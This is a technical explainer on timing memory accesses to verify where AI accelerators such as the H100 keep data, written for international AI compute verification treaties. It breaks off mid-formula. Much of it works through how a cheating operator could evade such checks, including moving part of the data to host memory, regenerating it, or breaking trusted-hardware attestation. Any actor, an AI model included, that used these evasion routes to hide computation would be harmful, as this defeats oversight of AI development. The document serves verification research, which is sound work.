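# Memory-Access Timing as Evidence of Where an AI Accelerator Keeps Its Data

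## What a verifier wants to know about an accelerator's memory

A verifier can use memory-access timing to check, from outside a computer, whether an AI accelerator holds particular data in its own memory. An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as NVIDIA's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU). The verifier asks a question that only someone with the data can answer, and times the reply. An accelerator reads data from its own memory faster than from anywhere else, so a correct answer that arrives in time is evidence that the data was in that memory. The direct evidence for this method on AI hardware is recent and comes mainly from one 2026 study of NVIDIA GPUs.

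Interest in the method comes largely from work on international agreements about AI. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) lists some rules that rival states might agree on, such as requiring developers to report their AI systems during and after training, and allowing data centres to run only models on an approved list. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that states may refuse such rules if they cannot tell whether the others comply. Hardware is a natural place to check. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that frontier AI needs huge computing resources, and that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But counting the accelerators in a building does not show an inspector what they are running. To find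 out, the inspector has to query machines that the inspected party owns and programs.

### Prover and verifier

The prover operates the hardware and answers the verifier's questions. The verifier times the answers and checks them. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which each is a government acting with all its domestic companies. The prover may be trying to break the rules unnoticed. The verifier may want to steal the prover's training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a test that reveals these secrets is unacceptable however well it works.

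A state that cheats on a treaty usually wants to stay hidden, which helps the verifier. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, whom a test deters once the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Because such an adversary has to escape notice every time, random checks can be worth making even if each one has only a modest chance of catching anything.

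### Why vendor attestation may not suffice

Accelerators already count their own activity, and a verifier could read those counters instead. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them, and that the H100 has no sealed log.

Attestation, which is evidence for a remote party about what a device holds or runs, is a stronger form of self-report. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the usual design. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of software it loads. It then signs the record of these hashes with a key that the vendor has certified, and the remote party checks the signature. Confidential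 computing, a set of features that shield a customer's code and data from the machine's operator, relies on this kind of attestation. NVIDIA offers confidential computing on the H100.

The design has a basic weakness against a state, because anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA control the certificates for their own products, and a government may have leverage over a vendor on its territory. The prover also has the chips in its own building, where it can attack them physically, whereas the designers of trusted hardware mainly had software attacks in mind. Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX and SEV, the protected-execution features of Intel and AMD processors. They also cite TEE.fail, a low-cost 2025 attack that uses a device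 on the server's memory bus, and add that NVIDIA treats advanced physical attacks as out of scope for its confidential computing mode.

Even an accurate report covers less than treaty verification requires. It describes one virtual machine, and the operator can run something else in another virtual machine on the same hardware. Gloria Z roughly calculates that in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a hidden 1 per cent of the computation would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days. That total is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

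Some researchers would still build on attestation. Harack and colleagues propose two approaches, one of which uses existing confidential computing, provided that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* presents a similar plan, which extends attestation to a whole data centre and adds tamper-evident cameras and access controls. Guards and cameras would make it much harder to attach a device to a memory bus. They do little about a vendor's keys or a circuit hidden in the silicon, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of an advanced chip after it has been made.

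A timing test needs no secret in the device. Monfared and colleagues distinguish four situations:

- neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy;
- only a protected enclave on the host is trustworthy;
- host and GPU both run in the vendor's confidential mode;
- the host is trustworthy and the GPU is not.

They design for the case where nothing can be trusted, and they present their measurements as heuristic indicators of use. It's possible that nobody needs such a method. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note whose author expects it to contain major errors, proposes a simpler remedy when two states want to run one agreed model. The GPUs would be put in Greenland, and an American and a Chinese technician would set up each one together. Timing is more relevant when the machines stay with their owner.

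### Where data can sit in an AI server

Registers are the storage closest to the arithmetic. They sit inside a computing core and hold the numbers in use at that instant. Caches, the next closest, are on the same piece of silicon and keep copies of recently used data. Both are far too small to hold a large model.

The accelerator's main store is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. It is also called device memory or VRAM. It normally holds the model weights while the accelerator works on them. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* lists an H100 as having about 100 gigabytes of HBM, which the cores can read at roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second. Both figures are rounded to powers or half-powers of ten.

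Everything else is outside the package. The server has ordinary DRAM, called host memory, which the accelerator usually reaches over PCIe, the standard link between an accelerator and the rest of its server. A neighbouring accelerator has its own HBM, and NVIDIA's faster NVLink can connect the two. The accelerator can reach memory in another server over the network through RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other's CPU. The disk, nowadays a solid-state drive, holds the most. The research note puts the rate from disk to HBM at about 10 gigabytes per second, some 300 times lower than the rate from HBM to the cores.

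Data stored farther away does not always take longer to reach. Cankaya gives one to two microseconds for a round trip by RDMA to another machine, while the maker of a very fast solid-state drive quotes an average of three microseconds for a small random read. A prover that needs fast access might therefore do better to keep data in a neighboring server's memory than on its own disk.

Speed here means two different things. Latency is the time that one access takes from request to reply. Bandwidth is the amount of data moved per second once transfers are under way. A removal van from another town has high latency, since nothing arrives for hours, and high bandwidth, since the whole household then arrives at once. The time to fetch an amount of data *S* is roughly

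*t* ≈ *L* + *S*/*B*

where *L* is the latency and *B* the bandwidth. For a few bytes the latency is nearly all of it. For ten gigabytes the latency vanishes and the bandwidth decides: on the rounded figures above, about three thousandths of a second from HBM and a full second from disk. A verifier can build a test on either quantity.

### The inference and its premises

The data that the prover must keep in the accelerator's memory is the challenge data. Residency is the property that this data sits in that memory when the verifier asks for it. The verifier cannot observe residency directly. It sees an answer and a time, and the step from there to residency rests on five premises:

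1. The verifier knows the challenge data, or can at least check an answer about it.
2. The prover cannot regenerate the data within the time allowed, whether from a formula or from a compressed copy.
3. Fetching the data from outside the accelerator's memory takes longer, by a margin that the verifier can measure.
4. The verifier's clock, and the channel to the accelerator, are reliable.
5. No other device produced the answer.

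If all five hold and a correct answer arrives before the deadline, the data was resident in this accelerator's memory.

Cankaya's list of ways to evade a memory challenge corresponds closely to these premises. A prover can attack premise 3 by storing the data elsewhere and hoping that the delay goes unnoticed, premise 2 by recomputing the data on demand, premise 5 by having another machine compute the answer, and premise 4 by disabling the checker. Premise 3 depends most on the building in question. Cankaya groups memory locations into response-time domains, sets of locations whose latencies differ by less than the verifier can measure. A prompt answer shows that the data is somewhere in a domain, but it shows that the data is in one particular accelerator only if no other memory belongs to that domain.

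Premise 1 is trivial when the verifier supplies the data, as a block of random numbers. It is harder to establish when the challenge data is the prover's own model, because the verifier may not see the weights. Cankaya addresses this with a commitment. The verifier receives only a hash of the response, and a secure facility on the prover's site can later check the data behind the hash.

The conclusion also applies only to the time of the question. A prover who knows when a question is coming could copy the data into HBM beforehand, answer honestly and then delete the data. The verifier would correctly infer that the data was in HBM when the question arrived, but would learn nothing about whether it was there an hour earlier. Verifiers therefore ask at times, and about parts of the data, that the prover cannot predict.

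### Possession, residency and execution

Residency is easy to confuse with two neighbouring claims.

**Possession** means that the prover has the data somewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which a device on the network stores hashes of a data centre's traffic. The verifier later picks a hash, and the prover must produce a record that matches it. The record may come from any archive, and the scheme does not depend on speed. The paper's extreme case is one hash for a month of traffic, which would take a month of recomputation to check.

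**Residency** also requires that the data be in this device's own memory when the verifier asks. The verifier has to set a deadline for the answer, because without one the prover could answer the same question from an archive.

**Execution** means that this device ran a particular computation. Residency does not imply execution, because a model in HBM can sit unused or be used for a forbidden purpose. Execution does not imply residency either, because an accelerator can run a model too large for its memory by loading it piece by piece from the host, though much more slowly. A correct answer to a challenge shows only that some device carried out the small computation the challenge required, not what other work was done that day.

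Researchers therefore treat proving execution as a separate problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which studies what can be learned from an electricity meter, assumes that the declared work ran and leaves the proof to other methods, including re-execution. Cankaya (2026) shows how re-execution can work in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. A second machine repeats the computation and compares the results bit by bit. Rounding errors build up in a pattern that depends on the software and hardware, so an exact match is evidence of how the prover produced the original result. Monfared and colleagues, who tested residency on an H100, state that their measurements are not cryptographic proof of correct execution.

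### Two uses of a memory challenge

A verifier can use a memory challenge to show that declared data is present. Suppose an operator declares that an accelerator holds a particular approved model. The verifier asks for a quick computation on randomly chosen parts of the weights, and an accelerator loaded with a different model cannot reply in time. Gloria Z suggests using such challenges to catch unreported workloads and swapped models. The accelerator can continue its ordinary work between challenges. However, the test covers only the memory that the declared model fills, so if the model takes up half of the HBM, the other half can hold anything.

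The other use is to show that no free memory is left. The verifier supplies random filler, which does not compress, and has the prover load it until the memory is full. If the device has capacity *C* and holds an amount *D* of filler, at most *C* − *D* is left for anything else. A covert training run needs memory for its weights and intermediate results, so a small remainder rules out many such runs. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo, applies the same principle to erasure, since filler that occupies the whole memory must have overwritten what was there before.

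*Notes on software based compute usage verification* calls this memory exhaustion and begins with an idealised version. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill 99 per cent of the prover's memory and asks for them back at the end of the inspection period. In theory, a program can still use the occupied memory as scratch space if it restores every bit afterwards, though the author thinks this gains the prover little. A much larger practical loophole is that a real server also has a disk and CPU memory, where the prover can store the random bits while it uses the HBM for something else. The verifier can prevent this by setting a deadline too short for the prover to retrieve the bits from there.

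The subtraction also requires the true value of *C*. If the device has more memory than the verifier believes, the filler can be fully resident and still leave the extra space free. Filling the memory also stops the operator from using the accelerator for useful work during the test. Monfared and colleagues compromise by permanently keeping challenge data in a large part of the HBM and letting the accelerator work in the rest.

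Cankaya treats both uses as optional additions to network taps, which record the traffic in and out of a group of servers. Taps capture only data that moves, so memory challenges add a check on what is in memory at a given moment. Cankaya prefers taps because a memory probe has to sit much closer to the machine it tests, and telling neighbouring memories apart may take one probe per server.

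## How much slower off-chip data is, and how a probe makes the difference measurable

A small read from outside an accelerator's package can take less than a microsecond (a millionth of a second) longer than the same read from HBM. That difference is too small to measure over an ordinary network, so the verifier makes the accelerator do a great many reads, or one very large one, until the extra time adds up to a tenth of a second or more.

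### Latency and bandwidth of each path

Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026), in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, timed single reads on the SXM version of the H100, which sits directly on a server board. A read took about 17 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) from the cache nearest the core, 145 from the larger cache that all the cores share, and 353 from HBM. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports a similar HBM result for the H100, about 659 clock cycles, or 333 to 360 nanoseconds at clock speeds of 1.98 to 1.83 gigahertz. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found 566 to 656 cycles on three other NVIDIA cards.

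*Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) lists the rated bandwidths of NVIDIA's chips and links. Manufacturers often add both directions of a link together, so PCIe 5.0 appears as 128 gigabytes per second. Because a prover fetching data uses only one direction, the table gives half of such totals.

| Path | Latency of one small read | Bandwidth, one direction | Figures from |
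|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to its own HBM | about 353 ns | 3,350 GB/s (SXM); 2,000 GB/s (PCIe card) | Manjunath and Ramachandra M; Khalilov and colleagues |
| H100 to host memory over PCIe 5.0 x16 | – | 64 GB/s | Khalilov and colleagues |
| H100 to other GPUs over NVLink 4 | – | 450 GB/s | Khalilov and colleagues |
| Server to another server's memory by RDMA | 1,000–2,000 ns | 25 GB/s through a 200-gigabit port | Cankaya; Khalilov and colleagues |
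| Server to a very fast NVMe solid-state drive | 3,000 ns for 512 bytes | about 10 GB/s | Cankaya; the research note on software-based verification |
| Processor to ordinary DRAM beside it | 70–200 ns | up to 500 GB/s (NVIDIA's Grace CPU) | Cankaya; Khalilov and colleagues |

The dashes mark latencies that a verifier would have to measure for itself. One of the open research questions Cankaya lists is how quickly different memories respond when measured from several points in the network and from a PCIe port inside the server.

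Cankaya takes the DRAM range from Shuhai, a memory benchmark presented in 2020 at FCCM, a conference on reconfigurable chips. For RDMA, Cankaya cites NVIDIA's figure of under 0.8 microseconds for its ConnectX-6 network card and the Wikipedia article on RDMA over Ethernet, which lists 1.3 microseconds for one adapter. The disk latency is Intel's figure for its P5800X drive, for which Intel also gives an average read latency below 6 microseconds. None of these figures is a measurement of a GPU reading remote memory. A verifier has to plan for the fastest path the prover could build, so it would be safer to assume 0.8 microseconds for RDMA than the one to two in the table.

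The last row of the table matters for test design because it shows that an ordinary processor reads the DRAM beside it in less time than an H100 core needs to reach its own HBM. HBM has much higher bandwidth, nearly seven times that of even Grace's memory. It is the fastest memory for the GPU, but another device may have faster access to a different memory.

### Why one read is too short to time from afar

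If a remote read takes one microsecond and a local one takes 353 nanoseconds, the difference is 647 nanoseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels roughly 200 metres in a microsecond, so 65 metres of extra cable between verifier and server would add the same delay, because the signal crosses it twice. Switches and operating systems also add delays that vary from one message to the next.

Cankaya thinks a single access might be enough to detect off-chip data if the probe sits at the challenged server's own network connection and the server uses software that bypasses the operating system's kernel. Cankaya puts the jitter (random variation in delay) on this path at tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, citing PCIe-bench, a 2018 study in which 99.9 per cent of the timings fell within 80 nanoseconds. An RDMA detour of one to two microseconds would then be about ten times the jitter. But PCIe-bench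 tested the link inside a server, so 80 nanoseconds is an optimistic figure for a path that also includes a network card. If the probe is farther away or the server uses standard networking software, the verifier has to enlarge the timing gap.

### A chain of dependent reads

One way is to repeat the read *n* times and time the whole series:

Δ*T* = *n* × (*L*<sub>remote</sub> − *L*<sub>local</sub>)

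where *L* is the latency of one read. An honest H100 needs about 0.35 seconds for a million reads from HBM. A prover that fetches each item by RDMA at one microsecond needs a full second, so the gap is 0.65 seconds. At two microseconds it is 1.65 seconds, and at NVIDIA's 0.8 microseconds it is 0.45 seconds. All three are easy to detect over a network. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the RDMA figures do not include the GPU's own path to the network card.

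The formula holds only if each read has to finish before the next one begins. But a GPU normally issues thousands of reads at once and does other work while they are under way, so their latencies overlap. *Demystifying the Nvidia Ampere Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Instruction-level Analysis* (2022) warns that this overlap makes latency measurements inaccurate, and avoids it with pointer chasing, a standard technique.

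In pointer chasing, the value at each memory location determines the address of the next location to read. For example, if location 5 contains 212 and location 212 contains 17, a program that starts at location 5 must read it before requesting location 212, and must read location 212 before requesting location 17. More cores do not speed this up, because only one read is possible at a time.

If the verifier instead sends a list of a million addresses, or picks them with a formula the prover knows, the prover can work out all the addresses at the start and request them together. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) reports that a GPU reads CPU memory over NVIDIA's fastest link in units of 128 bytes. At that size, the million answers total 128 megabytes, which a 25-gigabyte-per-second network port delivers in about five milliseconds. Making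 each read depend on the one before it therefore increases the delay from a few milliseconds to more than half a second.

The data must also be much larger than the accelerator's caches. Manjunath and Ramachandra M saw the full HBM latency only when the chain ran through more than 59 megabytes, because the H100's shared cache holds about 50. Khalilov and colleagues found that data small enough for the nearest cache took the same time to read wherever the original was stored. In their tests, once data from a neighbouring GPU's memory was in the shared cache, it was quicker to read than data in the CPU memory attached to the same GPU. The verifier therefore couldn't tell from a small challenge where the data was.

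Researchers proposed walks of this kind in 2003 to make sending e-mail take work. In the scheme, which Rosenthal's *On The Cost Distribution of a Memory Bound Function* describes, the sender walks through a table of incompressible data too large for any cache, and the recipient accepts the message only after the sender proves it did the walk. Rosenthal's own project, a system for preserving electronic journals, also needed deadlines, which caused difficulty partly because fast and slow memory systems differed by a factor of five. A deadline that a slow honest computer can meet gives a fast one five times as long as it needs. This is less of a problem for a verifier who knows which accelerator it is testing, because two of the H100s that Manjunath and Ramachandra M tested differed by only a few per cent.

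However, a chain of a million 128-byte reads touches at most 128 megabytes, or about 0.2 per cent of a 60-gigabyte challenge. If the prover has moved a share *f* of the data elsewhere, only that share of the reads is slow, and the expected gap shrinks to *f* × Δ*T*. Moving a tenth of the data reduces the expected gap from 0.65 seconds to 65 milliseconds. The verifier could lengthen the chain, but an honest H100 would need about 470 million reads and nearly three minutes to read all 60 gigabytes this way.

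### PoSME, a proof that depends on latency

*PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) uses pointer chasing for a more general purpose. Its protocol, Proof of Sequential Memory Execution, lets a prover show that it carried out a long series of memory operations in order. In each step the prover reads eight blocks of memory. It hashes each block's contents with a running value, and the result determines which block it reads next. It then overwrites one block, so the memory keeps changing and the prover has to store it rather than regenerate it from a formula. With the recommended settings, the prover takes 67 million steps in one gibibyte of memory, which takes a modern CPU two to three minutes.

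Almost all of this time is spent waiting for memory. Condrey found that hashing took less than 3.5 per cent of each step across 17 CPU platforms, so a chip with faster arithmetic would gain very little. Latency is also fairly stable over time. Condrey cites research showing that DRAM latency improved by a factor of only 1.3 over two decades, while bandwidth improved twentyfold.

PoSME proves that a prover carried out a number of steps, but Condrey states that it does not prove how much time they took. It is not a GPU residency test, and it runs slowly on GPUs. In Condrey's benchmark, the four GPU models tested were 14 to 19 times slower than their host CPUs. An H100 took about 82 microseconds per step, and its host CPU took about 6. If a verifier used PoSME to check an accelerator, a cheating prover could keep the data in host memory, run the steps on the CPU and answer sooner than an honest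 prover using the GPU.

Slow memory probably explains only part of that result. Eight block reads and one write at 353 nanoseconds each take about 3 microseconds, a small part of the H100's 82 microseconds. The rest presumably went to hashing in a single GPU thread, which is far slower than a CPU core. A simpler chain would narrow the difference but not remove it, because the CPU still accesses its DRAM faster than the GPU accesses its own. PoSME is also a single-author preprint.

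### A bulk read

The other way to enlarge the gap is to make the accelerator read a large amount of data, *S*. Then bandwidth decides:

Δ*T* = *S* × (1/*B*<sub>link</sub> − 1/*B*<sub>HBM</sub>)

An H100 SXM reads 60 gigabytes from HBM in about 18 milliseconds at its rated speed. Reading the same data over PCIe 5.0 x16 takes 938 milliseconds, about 920 milliseconds longer. The HBM read time is so small that Monfared and colleagues leave it out and approximate the gap as *S*/*B*<sub>PCIe</sub>, the data size divided by the PCIe bandwidth. They report an observed gap of over 350 milliseconds for a 60-gigabyte challenge on an H100, which suggests that their probe does not simply transfer every byte across the link once.

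Latency hardly affects a bulk read, because the requests overlap. By Little's law, the amount of data in transit equals bandwidth multiplied by latency. To read HBM at 3,350 gigabytes per second with a latency of 353 nanoseconds, an H100 must keep about 1.2 megabytes in transit, or 9 kilobytes for each of its 132 processing units. A 64-gigabyte-per-second link with a latency of two microseconds needs only 128 kilobytes. A prover can easily keep that much data in transit, so remote memory's higher latency adds almost nothing to the total read time.

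The time an accelerator needs to read data from its own memory depends on how the probe is written. When Manjunath and Ramachandra M had each thread issue eight reads at a time instead of two, the H100's bandwidth fell by 35 per cent, from about 3,060 to 1,990 gigabytes per second. At those rates, reading 60 gigabytes takes about 30 milliseconds instead of 20. The difference is small compared with a PCIe transfer, which takes nearly a second, but the verifier should still settle on the probe's code before setting a deadline.

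A bulk read is harder for a CPU to answer than a chain. Even Grace, which can read its own DRAM at up to 500 gigabytes per second, would need at least 120 milliseconds to read 60 gigabytes. Monfared and colleagues deliberately chose a bandwidth-bound test.

The weakness of a bulk read is that a prover can move part of the data at no cost. Suppose it leaves most of the challenge data in HBM, puts a share *f* in host memory and reads from both at once. The part from host memory arrives before an honest accelerator would have finished, provided that

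*f* ≤ *B*<sub>link</sub>/*B*<sub>HBM</sub>

For an H100 SXM on PCIe 5.0, this share is 1.9 per cent, or about 1.1 gigabytes out of 60. A looser deadline makes it larger, because in an allowed time *D* the prover can fetch up to *D* × *B*<sub>link</sub>, which is 6.4 gigabytes when *D* is a tenth of a second. The prover has to know early which data it will need, so that it can start fetching in time. A probe can keep the prover from knowing this in advance by making each location depend on the data just read, as a pointer chase does, while running enough separate chains at once to keep the HBM busy.

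### Faster links between CPU and GPU

The ratio of HBM bandwidth to link bandwidth varies widely between servers. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip (GH200) joins a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100, with a link called NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. The link is coherent, so each processor can read the other's memory directly and the hardware keeps their cached copies consistent. It is rated at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, about seven times the speed of PCIe 5.0. Grace Blackwell (GB200) uses the same technology to join one Grace CPU to two GPUs of the next generation. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) gives that generation's memory bandwidth as roughly 8,000 gigabytes per second.

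| System | HBM | Link to host memory | Ratio | Gap for 60 GB | Share movable at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, PCIe 5.0 | 3,350 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 52 | 0.92 s | 1.9% |
| H100 PCIe card | 2,000 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 31 | 0.91 s | 3.2% |
| Grace Hopper, 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 8.9 | 0.12 s | 11% |
| Grace Hopper, 144 GB | 4,900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 10.9 | 0.12 s | 9.2% |
| Grace Blackwell, per GPU | 8,000 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 17.8 | 0.13 s | 5.6% |

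The last three columns are calculated from rated speeds. The Grace Blackwell row also relies on the assumption that one GPU can use 450 gigabytes per second by itself. If the two GPUs had to split that bandwidth, the ratio for each would be about 36.

Measurements on Grace Hopper come fairly close to the ratings. *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024) reports 3,400 gigabytes per second from HBM, and *Pie* (2024) reports 419 from CPU to GPU, a ratio of about 8. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) compares Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell using the same program, which reads two arrays and writes a third. Grace Hopper reached 3,165 gigabytes per second from HBM and 345 from host memory, a ratio of 9. Grace Blackwell reached 3,963 and 304, a ratio of 13. Grace Blackwell's HBM result is only about half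 its rated speed, so a program better suited to the chip might show a larger ratio.

A coherent link reduces the gap for 60 gigabytes from nearly a second to about an eighth of a second. A verifier could still measure that delay over many networks if the prover had moved all the data to host memory. Partial moves are harder to detect. On Grace Hopper, a prover could keep about a tenth of the data in host memory without any delay, and a deadline of a tenth of a second would let it fetch 45 of the 60 gigabytes. That deadline could work for an H100 with PCIe, but Grace Hopper would need a much tighter one. Blackwell helps the verifier slightly, because its HBM is about twice as fast and its link is no faster. A later chip whose link improves more than its HBM would make detection harder.

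The verifier also has to calibrate its test against the fastest route to host memory, which default software does not necessarily use. Graddon and colleagues tested managed memory, in which NVIDIA's software moves data between CPU and GPU automatically. On Grace Blackwell, the GPU's first read of data the CPU had written ran at only 14 gigabytes per second, because the software moved the data piece by piece. At that rate, reading 60 gigabytes would take more than four seconds. A prover who maps host memory directly can read the same data in about 0.2 seconds, so a verifier who calibrated with managed memory would expect a delay about twenty times too long.

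### Measuring a response-time domain

Whether two memories fall into one response-time domain depends on the probe as well as the hardware. Let ε be the smallest difference in total answer time that the verifier can detect. A chain of *n* reads leaves two memories in one domain if

*n* × |*L*<sub>1</sub> − *L*<sub>2</sub>| < ε

and a bulk read of *S* bytes does so if

*S* × |1/*B*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*B*<sub>2</sub>| < ε.

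Suppose the probe can distinguish two total times only if they differ by more than ε = 10 milliseconds. A single small read then cannot distinguish HBM, another server's memory and a fast solid-state drive, so all three fall in one domain. A chain of a million reads adds up the differences, so it can separate any two memories whose latencies differ by more than 10 nanoseconds. Longer chains do not help against errors that grow with the chain, such as those caused by a chip running below its usual clock speed.

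A chain and a bulk read can also produce different domains on the same machine. NVIDIA's switches can connect up to 32 Grace Hopper chips into one system in which, according to Khalilov and colleagues, every GPU can read the others' memory at 450 gigabytes per second. Each GPU's link to its own CPU runs at the same speed, so a bulk read can separate the GPU's own HBM from the rest but cannot distinguish the CPU's memory from another GPU's. A chain could do so if their latencies differ enough. In the Swiss supercomputer that Khalilov and colleagues tested, four such chips are wired directly to one another, and the link between each pair runs at only 150 gigabytes per second. A bulk read from a single neighbour there takes about three times as long as one from the CPU's memory. Because the chips are the same in both systems, the verifier needs the wiring plan as well as the model number.

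Telling one server's memory from another's by timing is harder. Cankaya expects it to work with a probe close to the server, but knows of no demonstration at any point in a network.

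## Data that cannot be compressed or recomputed in time

A timely answer is not evidence of residency if the prover can decompress the data or recompute it before the deadline. The verifier can prevent this by filling the memory with random data, or by having the prover generate the data with a procedure too slow to repeat in that time.

### Random data and what it costs to send

Nobody can reliably compress random data, because there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> different strings of *N* bits and a memory *y* bits smaller has only 2<sup>*N*−*y*</sup> possible states. The smaller memory can therefore represent at most one string in every 2<sup>*y*</sup>. A prover that tries to save just ten bytes (80 bits) has less than one chance in 10<sup>24</sup> of being able to store a random string exactly, however much computing power it has.

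Model weights may be compressible, because training can leave patterns in them. A prover that has to answer questions about its own weights might keep a compressed copy and expand the parts it needs. The counting argument therefore applies only to data that the verifier draws at random.

The prover can also leave out a small part of the data and hope the verifier doesn't ask about it. If a share *f* of the blocks is missing and the verifier asks about *r* blocks chosen at random, the prover passes with probability of about (1 − *f*)<sup>*r*</sup>. To reduce this to one in a thousand, the verifier needs 66 questions if a tenth of the data is missing and 688 if a hundredth is missing. At a millisecond per question, 688 questions take less than a second.

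Sending the data takes longer. Amodo estimates that streaming 500 terabytes, enough to fill the memory and disks of a whole rack, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. The 60 gigabytes that Monfared and colleagues use to challenge a single H100 would arrive in 1.2 seconds over the same link.

The verifier must also know the right answers. It can keep a full copy of the data, or choose its questions in advance and keep only those answers. It can also generate the data from a secret key and store only the key, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the generator as well as on the counting argument.

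### Why a simple generator fails

To avoid transferring all the data, the verifier can send a short seed and have the prover generate the data from it. But the prover then has everything it needs to regenerate the data.

If each block is the hash of the seed and the block's number, a cheating prover could compute blocks when asked for them and use the whole memory for something else. Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes per second on a server CPU, or about 24 nanoseconds per hash, which is much less than the 353 nanoseconds an honest H100 needs to look up a block in HBM.

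Computing each block from the one before helps only a little. The millionth block then takes a million hashes to compute from the seed, but the prover can store every hundredth block and recompute any other with at most 99 hashes. That takes at most 2.4 microseconds and frees 99 per cent of the memory.

The verifier needs a procedure that the prover can run once from start to finish in a reasonable time, but cannot use to quickly recompute any block it has deleted. Researchers developed such procedures to remove malware from small devices.

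### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol that uses a memory challenge to show that the prover has overwritten its memory. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik published the first one based purely on software. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes how it works. The verifier sends as much random data as the prover's memory can hold. The prover then computes an HMAC, a digest that depends on both the data and a key, using the last bits it received as the key. Because the key comes last, the prover has to keep all the data until the end. If it had the key from the start, it could compute the HMAC as the data arrived and delete each part immediately.

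Perito and Tsudik gave only an informal argument for the security of this protocol. The protocol also fails if the prover has outside help, since a second device that receives the same stream can compute the digest and send it back. Designers therefore assumed that the prover could communicate only with the verifier. Ensuring this for a wireless device might require jamming or a metal enclosure.

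Jakobsson's memory-printing, also from 2010, relies more on timing. Cankaya explains that the device fills its free RAM with pseudo-random data in a scattered order. Malware that remains active takes up some of that RAM, so part of the data has to go into flash storage, which is much slower, and the delay reveals the malware. This is close to a residency test for an accelerator, with RAM in place of HBM and flash in place of host memory. The method was hard to run remotely because network timing varied too much, so the preferred verifier was a SIM card inside the device.

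Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs found a way to avoid both the long transfer and the easy shortcut in 2011. Their protocol uses a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes with one-way arrows between them that never lead back to where they started. The nodes with arrows into a node *v* are its parents. The prover gives every node a label:

*L*(*v*) = *H*(*v* ‖ *L*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>))

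Here *H* is a hash function set by the verifier's seed, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*k*</sub> are the parents of *v*, and ‖ joins strings end to end. Computing a label requires first having the labels of all its parents. The prover fills its memory with labels, and the verifier asks for some of them.

The three researchers analysed this as a pebbling game. A pebble on a node means the prover has that node's label in memory, and the prover may place a pebble only on a node whose parents all have pebbles. The number of pebbles represents memory, and the number of moves represents computation. The verifier wants a graph on which a prover with too few pebbles needs very many moves.

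The work in the 2011 protocol grows with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias reduced this in 2014, but could guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the prover's memory. Their prover must also compute labels after it receives the question, so the verifier cannot use a short deadline to distinguish honest provers from cheats.

### Depth-robust graphs

A six-node example shows why some graphs are better than others. The prover computes the labels of nodes 1 to 6 and has to keep labels 4, 5 and 6.

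In a chain, each node's only parent is the node before it. A cheating prover with room for two labels keeps labels 3 and 5. It can then compute label 4 from label 3, or label 6 from label 5, with one hash, so it can answer any question almost at once.

Now suppose every node has an arrow to every later node. If the prover keeps only labels 5 and 6, it needs four hashes to produce label 4, because it has to compute labels 1, 2 and 3 first. If it keeps 2 and 4 instead, it needs four hashes to produce label 6, because it has to compute 1, 3, 5 and 6 in that order. Whichever two labels it keeps, at least one of the three possible questions takes four hashes to answer.

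Graphs with this property are called depth-robust. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines the property for a graph with μ output nodes, whose labels the prover has to keep. The graph is (μ, γ)-depth-robust if removing any set *R* of fewer than μ nodes leaves at least μ − |*R*| outputs with a path of length γ or more leading to them. The removed nodes represent labels that the cheating prover has stored and doesn't need to compute. The six-node graph is (3, 3)-depth-robust because every such path has at least three arrows.

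The deadline enters through one inequality. Let *q* be the number of hashes that the prover can compute before time runs out. If

*q* < γ

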